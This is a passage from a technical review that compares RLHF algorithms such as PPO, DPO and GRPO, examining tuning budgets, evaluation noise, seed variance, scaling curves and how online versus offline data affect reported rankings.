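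Training length may account for part of PPO's improvement. If each PPO run used all the prompts in its dataset, Ahmadian and colleagues updated the policy about 220 times, while Xu and colleagues updated it more than 6,000 times, at ten times the learning rate. A short run cannot be the whole explanation, because REINFORCE reached 55.3% with the same batches and learning rate as the weaker PPO. Something specific to that version of PPO limited its performance, and the earlier tests of λ suggest that the critic's bias was one cause.

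Response length makes the win rates harder to interpret. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama dialogue runs, responses averaged 16.5 tokens for PPO, 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 was prompted to judge which response was more helpful, which puts a response of about a dozen words at a disadvantage. RLOO beat DPO with much shorter responses, so length wasn't the only factor. But the paper reports no length-adjusted win rates, so we can't tell how much of PPO's deficit came from brevity and how much from worse content.

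The size of the KL penalty can also create or remove one method's lead over another. Both studies set β to 0.1 for PPO in their main dialogue runs. At 0.2, Xu and colleagues' PPO scored 0.629, only slightly above DPO's best result of 0.611, so a study that had tried only that value for PPO would have reported a near tie.

Neither ranking shows which algorithm is better for dialogue in general. Unlike DPO, PPO depends on a separate reward model, so a better reward model could raise PPO's results without any improvement in its optimiser. Xu and colleagues say they did not study how to train a good reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues' results support the narrower conclusion that their configuration of PPO was worse than simpler policy gradient methods trained on the same reward model.

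### DPO as the weak baseline in a safety test

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a public dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each pair of responses has labels for whether each response is safe, which is more helpful, and which is safer. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They evaluated the trained models using scoring models released with the dataset.

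The table covers one starting model with supervised training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and another with further training on SafeRLHF's safe responses. The helpfulness scores are relative to a model released with the dataset.

| Method | Starting model | Comparisons used | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Alpaca | all | 55.4% | −4.19 |
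| DPO | safe responses | all | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO | safe responses | without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO | safe responses | one safe and one unsafe response only | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | safe responses | the model's own new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | Alpaca | all | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | safe responses | all | 99.6% | 4.47 |

A comparison that started both methods from the Alpaca model would give PPO a 44-point lead in safety. Better starting data and filtering raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points without any change to its loss. Of those points, 16.4 came from the starting model, 9.0 from removing pairs of two unsafe responses, and 15.0 from removing pairs of two safe responses. Repeated sampling closed the remaining gap, with iterated DPO reaching a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

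Filtering had the opposite effect on PPO. When Xu and colleagues kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, PPO's safety rate fell from 99.5% to 94.9%, slightly below DPO's 95.8% on the same kind of data. The two methods probably started from different models, because the unfiltered PPO result in this test matches the run from the Alpaca model, whereas DPO started from the model trained on safe responses. This confounds the comparison, but it still shows that the same choice of data can help one method and hurt the other.

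The filtered PPO model also often refused to answer, and its helpfulness fell to −8.04. When every pair contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one, the reward model learns only about safety, and a refusal is always safe. A model can therefore have a safety rate of 94.9% and still be of little practical use. Removing the pairs of two safe responses had a similar but smaller effect on DPO, whose helpfulness fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

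The ranking of PPO and iterated DPO can depend on the safety measure. Starting from the Alpaca model, iterated DPO had a higher safety rate than PPO (99.9% against 99.5%), but PPO had the better average harm score (−12.08 against −11.07, where lower is safer). With the original Llama, iterated DPO did better on both measures.

In these results, PPO was both safer and more helpful than DPO when the two methods had the same starting model and the same unfiltered comparisons. The results do not support a general claim that PPO produces safer models, because DPO matched PPO's safety rate once it trained on fresh responses. PPO was still more helpful, scoring 4.47 against DPO's −2.96 from the same starting model. All of these scores come from learned models judging responses to this dataset's prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well either model would resist deliberate attacks.

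### Programming

In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, the reward came from running tests on each program, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the comparison. For iterated DPO on APPS, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were correct. When all five failed, the preferred program was a correct solution from the dataset.

The table gives the percentage of APPS problems that at least one of five programs solved. "Start" is the supervised model before PPO or DPO.

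| Code Llama size | Introductory: start | Iterated DPO | PPO | Competition: start | Iterated DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO beat iterated DPO at every size, but it did not improve on the supervised model at 7 billion parameters. On problems of intermediate difficulty, the supervised model scored 7.8% and the PPO model 7.6%. The paper's abstract says that PPO surpasses other alignment methods "in all cases" and does not mention this exception. PPO's gains grew with model size. Larger models may write more programs that pass, which would give PPO more informative rewards, but Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

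The gap was much wider on CodeContest, where each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and could submit 10. The supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterated DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none, and after one pass over the data it often produced meaningless code.

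A DPO run that takes a model from 15.2% to zero is a poor baseline. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but report only one learning rate. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation result. They do not describe doing the same for DPO, and it seems unlikely that they did, because ordinary DPO also scored zero on the validation problems, where the starting model had solved 10.3%.

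DPO also depended much more on its starting model. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, DPO solved an average of 0.24% of APPS problems without supervised training on the task and 12.8% with it, while PPO solved 13.8% without it and 15.1% with it. These results are good evidence that PPO works better than DPO when the starting model's outputs differ from the training data, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned DPO run cannot learn to program, because the experiments varied little in DPO besides batch size, β and the starting model.

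### The gap between methods and the effect of data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a much smaller gap between the two methods. It separately varied the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. Better preference data brought the largest improvements, followed by the choice of algorithm. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and up to 1.2% in general domains. Even the maths gap is about a twelfth of the gap in Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama dialogue runs, though the tests differ.

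*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning methods, compares the 2.5% with an 8% improvement from better data in the same study. The size of a data effect depends on which datasets a study includes, since adding a worse dataset would make it larger. But the comparison shows that differences between commonly used datasets can easily hide a difference between algorithms. If a published DPO model and a published PPO model were trained on different data, a gap of two or three points between them is not evidence that one algorithm is better.

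*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites the study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. This goes somewhat further than the study's own summary, which reports a small lead for PPO. The review estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as training with DPO. Someone with a fixed budget could spend the difference on more DPO runs or better data, so PPO's small lead may not be a practical advantage.

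Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect within the helpful-and-harmless dataset. When they trained on only one of its subsets, which covers helpfulness, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544, barely above the supervised model's 0.532. PPO's drop of 0.116 was slightly larger than its lead of 0.103 over DPO on the full dataset.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) varies the data while holding the DPO training procedure fixed. It scores the comparisons in several public datasets for reward and quality, and selects from them to build a smaller mixture called UltraMix. Models trained on UltraMix outperformed models trained on larger individual datasets across a range of benchmarks. A DPO baseline can therefore be weak because of its dataset even when its optimiser is well tuned. The study does not train PPO models, so it does not show whether PPO's reward model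 would benefit as much from the same selection.

### A comparison from 2025

More recent work uses the same reward model for each method. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using about 7,500 prompts from real users. They mainly wanted to know whether models give better answers if they first write out their reasoning, so they trained each model with and without this step. The DPO pairs came from the starting model's own responses and did not change as the policy improved.

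The table shows the results for the two base models after supervised training. The average covers seven benchmarks of chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge. IFEval, which is not part of the average, tests whether a model's output meets simple constraints, such as containing no commas.

| Model | Reasons first | Average: DPO | PPO | GRPO | IFEval: DPO | PPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
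| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 51.4 | 42.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 57.1 | 50.3 | 46.8 |

GRPO had the highest average score in every row, followed by PPO and then DPO. PPO led DPO by 1.9 to 3.1 points, closer to the small gaps in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* than to either large gap from 2024. GRPO's lead over PPO fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that policy gradient methods without a critic can do better. But GRPO also scales its advantages differently from PPO, so its lead does not show that removing the critic caused the improvement.

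The order was almost reversed on IFEval. GRPO had the lowest score in all four rows, between 8 and 20 points below the supervised model it started from, and DPO had the highest score in three. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's difficulty in judging whether a response obeys constraints like IFEval's. If they are right, DPO may have done better because it optimised the reward less, as in the earlier example where a weaker optimiser does better by stopping sooner. Checking this would require the reward and KL divergence of each model.

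PPO's lead over DPO also depended on the reference answers for Llama. WildBench, one of the chat benchmarks, has a judge compare each response with one from GPT-4, on a scale from −100 to 100. For Llama without reasoning, PPO scored 23.4 and DPO 14.4. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the same trained models and prompts but replaced the GPT-4 answers with stronger ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods scored −51.8. With Qwen, PPO kept its lead over DPO.

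## Large hyperparameter sweeps, repeated runs and fitted training curves

PPO and DPO changed places in the 2024 rankings largely because the studies configured PPO differently. One remedy is to tune every method over a range of settings and compare the best results. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 3,500 training runs in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. Their top group excluded PPO and contained DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO, IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss) and best-of-N cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses. The data support the narrower conclusion that GRPO, REINFORCE and an online version of DPO did better than a lightly tuned PPO.

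### A ranking from 3,500 runs

All the runs started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a learned reward model, summarising them with a rule-based reward, and helpful-and-harmless dialogue with a learned reward model. For each algorithm, Spangher and colleagues tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one further setting, which gave 27 combinations. They picked the best runs by reward and by overlap with the reference text. They then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare the chosen policies with the supervised model on 200 prompts. The table gives some of the win rates in per cent.

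| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

GRPO, DPO and both versions of REINFORCE beat PPO on both tasks. IPO and best-of-N cloning beat it only on summaries and scored slightly or clearly below it on dialogue, so the abstract's grouping of top methods does not hold for every task. DPO was trained with new preferences collected during training, so its result is weak evidence about the offline DPO in the 2024 comparisons.

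PPO's third setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampled tokens are. The sweep did not vary λ, the clipping range or the number of passes over each batch. Changing λ and clipping made a large difference in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue runs, so a sweep that omits them can easily miss PPO's best configuration. Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO's limits on the size of its updates hold it back, but they would have needed to vary the clipping range to test this.

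GRPO, DPO and both versions of REINFORCE might also have done better with a lower learning rate, since on all three tasks they did best at the lowest one tested.

The paper lists 17 algorithms in the abstract, 16 in the introduction and 18 in the table of win rates. With 18 algorithms, 27 combinations and three tasks, the grid contains 1,458 runs, less than half the stated total. Some of the best runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is missing from the description of the grid, so the real search was probably larger. Spangher and colleagues do not mention random seeds or repeated runs, so the large total is not evidence that they trained any configuration more than once.

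### The judge's errors

With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or about 3.5 points. If the two methods' errors are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 5 points. It may be smaller here because both methods answered the same prompts. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. DPO's leads of 11 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue are each about two standard errors.

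If all 18 algorithms were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap of about 13 points between the highest and lowest win rates. The actual gaps were 40 points on summaries and 27 on dialogue. The results are therefore enough to separate strong methods from weak ones, but differences of one or two points within the top group are very weak evidence that one method is better.

The judge also makes mistakes. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors are random and a method's true win rate is $p$, the measured win rate is on average

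$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

A true win rate of 60% would appear as 54%, only about one standard error above a tie. A true difference of 10 points between two methods would shrink to 4, and measuring it with the same relative precision would take about six times as many prompts. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Assuming a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, I calculate that 200 prompts give that chance when the measured win rate is about 60%, which corresponds to a true rate of 75%.

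However, the formula never gives more than 70%, and GRPO scored 75%. The excess is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. The judge may be more accurate when one response is clearly better than the other. Its errors could also be systematic. The reward model and the judge are both Gemma models, so a policy that learns to exploit the preferences of one might score well with the other. More prompts would not remove this kind of error.

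### How tuning selects lucky runs

Reporting the best of many runs introduces a further error. Suppose 27 runs are equally good on average and their scores differ only by chance. The best of them will still score well above the average. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives the general formula. If a single run scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, then the best of $n$ independent runs does so with probability $F(v)^n$, and its expected score is

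$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)] = \int v\; dF^n(v)$$

For normally distributed scores, this gives the following values:

| Number of runs | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | 0 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.51 |

Suppose two methods both average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a research team does 27 runs of its own method and three of the other, it should expect best scores of about 64.0% and 61.7%. The 2.3-point lead comes entirely from unequal tuning.

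Some of this luck comes from the evaluation. A model may happen to do well on the prompts used to choose it, and testing it on fresh prompts removes this advantage. Luck in training is harder to detect, because the chosen model really is better than the other candidates and still does well on new prompts. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) makes this point about neural networks in general. When validation scores predict test scores, training more models raises the test score of the one selected, so results from teams that trained different numbers of models are not directly comparable. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings first, then training again with new seeds and reporting those runs.

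Most methods in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* had the same nominal hyperparameter grid, so luck should not have systematically favoured any one of them. Luck still makes the ranking noisier, because each method's place depends on a single selected run per task.

*Show Your Work* (2019) recommends reporting the expected best validation score for every tuning budget up to the one used. Suppose four runs scored 50, 52, 54 and 60. Averaging the higher score from each of the six possible pairs gives 56.7, an estimate of the expected best score from two runs. Drawing the two runs with replacement gives 56.0, because it sometimes picks the same run twice. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares several such estimators and shows that some are biased, which can matter when two searches have similar results. The method assumes that researchers chose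 their settings at random, so it does not strictly apply to grid search.

These curves can cross. A method that needs careful tuning may look worse than another after five runs but better after fifty, and a table of final scores would show only one of these results.

### What a fair tuning budget could mean

There are several quantities that a study could hold equal, and they favour different methods:

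| Equal quantity | Methods that benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Training runs | expensive methods, and methods with few settings |
| Computation | cheap methods, which can make more runs |
| Newly generated responses | offline methods, and methods that reuse each batch |
| Expert time | familiar methods with reliable default settings |

A grid search over three values each of DPO's learning rate, β and number of passes has 27 combinations. PPO has at least six important settings: two learning rates, β, λ, the clipping range and the number of passes over each batch. Testing three values of each takes 729 combinations. With 27 runs, a researcher can cover the whole DPO grid but less than 4% of the PPO grid.

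Giving both methods the same computing budget helps DPO even more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that a PPO run takes four to eight times as much computation as a DPO run, so the computation for 27 PPO runs would be enough for 108 to 216 DPO runs. Even if the extra settings were no better than the others, the expected best DPO run would rise from 2.0 to between 2.5 and 2.8 standard deviations above the average. This is an advantage for someone who wants the best model for a given computing budget, but it distorts a comparison meant to find out which objective or gradient estimator works better.

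Counting only new responses leaves out the work of generating and labelling an offline dataset. Among online methods, this measure favours PPO, which makes several passes over each batch, over GRPO, which samples a whole group of responses per prompt. Expert time is the hardest to measure. Spangher and colleagues chose their settings after talking to the methods' inventors, which probably helped, but years of practice with one algorithm can still improve its results more than a grid of 27 runs improves another's. They describe their budget as fixed computation, but their grid roughly equalises the number of runs instead.

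### DPO-type losses after equal tuning

Methods are easier to tune equally when they need similar amounts of compute and have similar settings. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight offline losses, including DPO, and tested each with at least six values of β and four learning rates. Every method first received the same supervised training.

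On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. With 500 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these seven are practically tied. The eighth, ASFT, reached 87.2%, but it would have looked like a failed method in its original form, which had no β. Adding and tuning β raised its win rate by 43.4 points, eight times the gap between the best and worst tuned losses.

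A difference did emerge with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on more varied instructions. Four of the losses are pairwise, like DPO's, and depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four are pointwise and push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark with a language model as judge, the pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of every pairwise loss outscoring every pointwise one would be 1 in 70. A single lucky configuration probably doesn't explain the gap, because the pairwise losses also all beat the pointwise ones on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, when each loss's three best configurations were averaged.

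Most of these results are based on preferences judged by language models. The study also tested maths problems, where the pairwise losses did as well or better. It includes no PPO runs.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead gave every method the same settings. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the 19 comparisons.

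This is weaker than showing that the variants are equally good. One of them, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points and still missed the corrected significance threshold, because five runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO leave a lot of uncertainty. The identical settings also don't guarantee a fair comparison. SimPO, the only variant that did significantly worse, divides each response's log-probability by its length. For two 100-token responses whose log-probabilities differ by 10, a β of 0.1 turns the difference into 1 in a DPO-style loss but only 0.01 in SimPO's. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit may therefore come from too small a β.

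The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li points out that a benchmark with only one model size, like that of Spangher and colleagues, cannot detect such a reversal.

Li also found that the data-shuffling program ignored the seed, so repeated runs with different seeds were identical. After a correction, DPO's standard deviation was 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion. The results at 7 billion still list a standard deviation of zero for both DPO and SimPO, so the two-point gap between them probably comes from one distinct run of each method.

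### Sampling the same model again

A score can also change without any new training, because a language model samples its answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on maths problems with 20 evaluation seeds each. Scores for the same trained model varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions, which have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points. Changing the hardware also shifted some AIME scores by up to 8 points.

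Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under common conditions. The Open-RS paper had reported that its models, trained with reinforcement learning, gained 10 to 15% over their starting model. Averaged over ten evaluation seeds, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and Open-RS1 scored 28.9%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0%. Its lead of 8.3 points over the starting model is about three standard errors, given the spread between seeds, so resampling alone probably does not explain it.

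Averaging over many seeds makes the score on these 30 problems precise but doesn't make the problems more representative. DeepScaleR also had a large lead on AIME 2025 (8.0 points), where several other models lost most of their advantage.

### Training again with a new seed

Training the model again tests the algorithm itself. Four papers from 2026 repeated their comparisons with GRPO over three training seeds, all on maths problems with checkable answers. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) includes runs of VC-PPO, a version of PPO with a better-trained critic. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes Cue-GRPO and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes VEPO, both modifications of GRPO. The table gives each method's lead over GRPO in percentage points.

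| Source | Method and measure | First run | Second run | Third run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | VC-PPO, average of six benchmarks | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Cue-GRPO, one attempt per problem | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Cue-GRPO, 256 attempts per problem | +3.4 | +4.4 | +2.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | VEPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | +2.1 | +2.4 | +2.1 |

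VC-PPO and GRPO look tied in the first run, but VC-PPO leads by 0.9 points over three runs. Three runs are still weak evidence. On AIME 2024 alone, GRPO was ahead by 0.6 points in the first run and behind by 3.3 in the second.

The paper's main experiment is the second of three Cue-GRPO runs, and the most favourable. Its one-point lead with a single attempt almost disappears when the three runs are averaged, but the lead with 256 attempts appears in all three. *QLPO* (2026) found a similar contrast. Its method improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation between most of the runs, but shortened responses by 27% on one model and 49% on another.

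VEPO and GRPO used the same three seeds, which made the comparison more precise. The methods' scores had standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6 points, but the difference between their scores varied by less than 0.2. Three runs are still a small sample, so if scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation can plausibly be from half to six times the calculated one.

There is less evidence on seeds outside maths. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five paths and measured how far their answers agreed with a political party's positions. Over three seeds, the typical standard deviation of this agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the path. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on later GRPO training varied. Repeating a full RLHF experiment would also mean training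 a new reward model, so changing only the policy's seed leaves out the variation from reward model training.

### Separating speed from the final level

Even well-repeated runs can give a misleading ranking if they all stop too early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, addressed this by fitting a curve to the whole training run. With $R_0$ as the initial pass rate on held-out problems and $C$ as the computation used so far, the pass rate is

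$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$A$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. A slow method with a high $A$ can score below a faster method in short runs but overtake it in longer ones.

Two of their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model show how this happens. With a batch size of 768, the fit gave an $A$ of 0.610 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, $A$ rose to 0.645 but $C_{\text{mid}}$ rose to 10,909 GPU-hours. The table uses the fitted curves and assumes an initial pass rate of 0.30 for illustration.

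| GPU-hours | 4,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size 768 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

A study that stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would recommend the smaller batch. Researchers can often foresee this kind of mistake by fitting curves to early results. In a set of runs lasting 16,000 GPU-hours, curves fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times to find out how much $A$ varies by chance, and settled on a margin of 0.02. The two batch sizes differ in $A$ by 0.035, which is more than that margin.

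Many popular modifications changed the speed of improvement more than the final level, $A$. For example, three ways of normalising advantages performed about equally well, including GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. Other details did change the final level. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. However, removing this correction from the final recipe made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a component's value depends on the rest of the algorithm.

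The clipping threshold also affected $A$ for DAPO, which rose with the threshold up to a point and then fell. A poorly chosen threshold can therefore look like a permanent limit of the method, and longer training would not correct it. CISPO, a loss that caps the probability ratio but keeps every token's gradient, was much less sensitive to its threshold, and Khatri and colleagues chose it for their recipe. In Li's experiments, however, a version of CISPO with the shared settings scored 5.2% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the untrained model.

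$A$ is the level at which a particular recipe plateaus, which may be well below what the best policy for the objective would reach. The experiments also used maths and code with checkable answers, no KL penalty and no critic. In RLHF, over-optimisation causes true reward to fall, which a curve that can only rise and level off would not capture, so researchers would need to measure true reward separately throughout training.

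## Experiments that separate the optimiser from the data

PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss, the source of their responses and whether they use a separate reward model, and any of these differences could produce a gap between their results. Online DPO helps to separate these effects because it keeps DPO's loss but applies it to the policy's own new responses, which a reward model ranks. Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO was a version of online DPO with only a few rounds of new responses.

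Four studies vary these parts more systematically. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares new and stored responses under the same loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) identifies which responses the data must contain. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds GRPO to the comparison. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations for the gap between online and offline methods.

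| Training | Loss | Source of responses | Separate reward model | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | policy gradient with critic | current policy | yes | none of the four |
| GRPO | policy gradient, no critic | current policy | yes | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Online DPO or IPO | pairs | current policy | yes | Tang and colleagues, Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Replayed online data | pairs | an earlier online run, shuffled | yes | Tang and colleagues |
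| DPO on the starting policy's responses | pairs | policy before training | yes | Lanchantin and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues |
| HyPO | pairs, plus a KL penalty | dataset for the pairs, current policy for the penalty | no | Song and colleagues |
| Offline DPO or IPO | pairs | dataset | no | Tang and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues |

Lanchantin and colleagues use "offline DPO" for training on responses that the starting policy wrote and a reward model ranked, but Swamy and colleagues call the same method "online DPO". Their comparisons of offline and online DPO therefore measure different steps. Swamy and colleagues replace the dataset's pairs with the policy's own responses, while Lanchantin and colleagues start with the policy's own responses and keep them up to date as the policy trains.

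### The same loss on new and stored responses

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss throughout. They left out PPO because it is not clear how to train it on stored responses, and because IPO needs no critic. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena conversations. The offline runs trained directly on these labels. In the online runs, a smaller preference model trained on the same labels ranked the policy's new responses. The policy and this smaller model each had 770 million parameters.

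At equal KL divergence, the online runs generally had higher win rates than the offline runs, and their best checkpoints were better on all four tasks. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They then tested five other explanations.

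Online training might do better than offline training because it covers a wider variety of responses. To test this, researchers saved all the response pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them. This policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. Training on the same pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly. Slight shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavy shuffling did. Since the responses, labels and loss were the same, the order must have mattered. Each pair was most useful when the policy was still likely to write such responses.

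Low-quality responses in the datasets could also limit offline training. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly and left it well below the policies that generated the data. A pairwise loss can have this effect when the starting policy rarely produces either response. If both have a probability of one in a million, training can make the better one a hundred times as likely and still leave it at one in ten thousand.

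The third explanation was accuracy at choosing the better of two responses. The preference models reached 70% to 90% on their training data, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. But among the offline runs, more accurate policies did not write noticeably better responses. Online policies were no better than chance on the dataset's pairs, yet they wrote the best responses. No policy, online or offline, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. An optimal policy should, so this is further evidence that all of them ended far from the optimum.

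To test whether the pairwise loss caused the gap, Tang and colleagues trained policies on only the better response of each pair. Online training still did better on two of three tasks, but the gap disappeared on the third, Chat Arena. With this loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The harm from shuffling therefore depends on the loss, and wider coverage may explain more of the gap when the loss is not pairwise.

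As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between training on shuffled and ordinary online data shrank considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and training on the original offline data shrank more slowly. These models are small and old by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about today's largest policies.

A final experiment varied how close the stored responses were to the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from that policy worked better than pairs in which both came from later policies. A bigger quality difference within each pair did not help by itself. These findings fit the shuffling result and suggest that choosing the data carefully can improve offline training.

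### How well the data must cover possible responses

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason for offline DPO to need better data. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. They prove that the optimisation gap for the true reward is then at most of order

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{\pi,\,x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

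Here $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above the reference model's. If the reference model gives some response zero probability, $C$ is infinite and DPO has no guarantee.

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose the optimal policy gives these two probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. This multiplies each probability by $e^{-0.1/\beta}$, and the third response gets the rest, which is 10% at β=1 and 86% at β=0.05. Unlike Xu and colleagues' example of a missing response, this one does not rely on a single comparison, and the implicit reward is nearly right wherever there are data.

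RLHF has a similar bound, but its $C$ covers only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned rewards all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF policy's KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. The assumption is reasonable because implementations often clip or normalise rewards. Without bounded rewards, a reward model could overrate the missing response without limit, and RLHF would fail too.

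For real language models, the contrast is less sharp. A softmax gives every response some probability, so DPO's $C$ is finite, though extremely large. RLHF's $C$ can also be very large. With $R=1$ and β=0.05, the closed-form optimum can make a response up to $e^{40}$ times as likely as the reference model does. The theorem explains how offline training can go wrong, but it does not predict the size of the gap.

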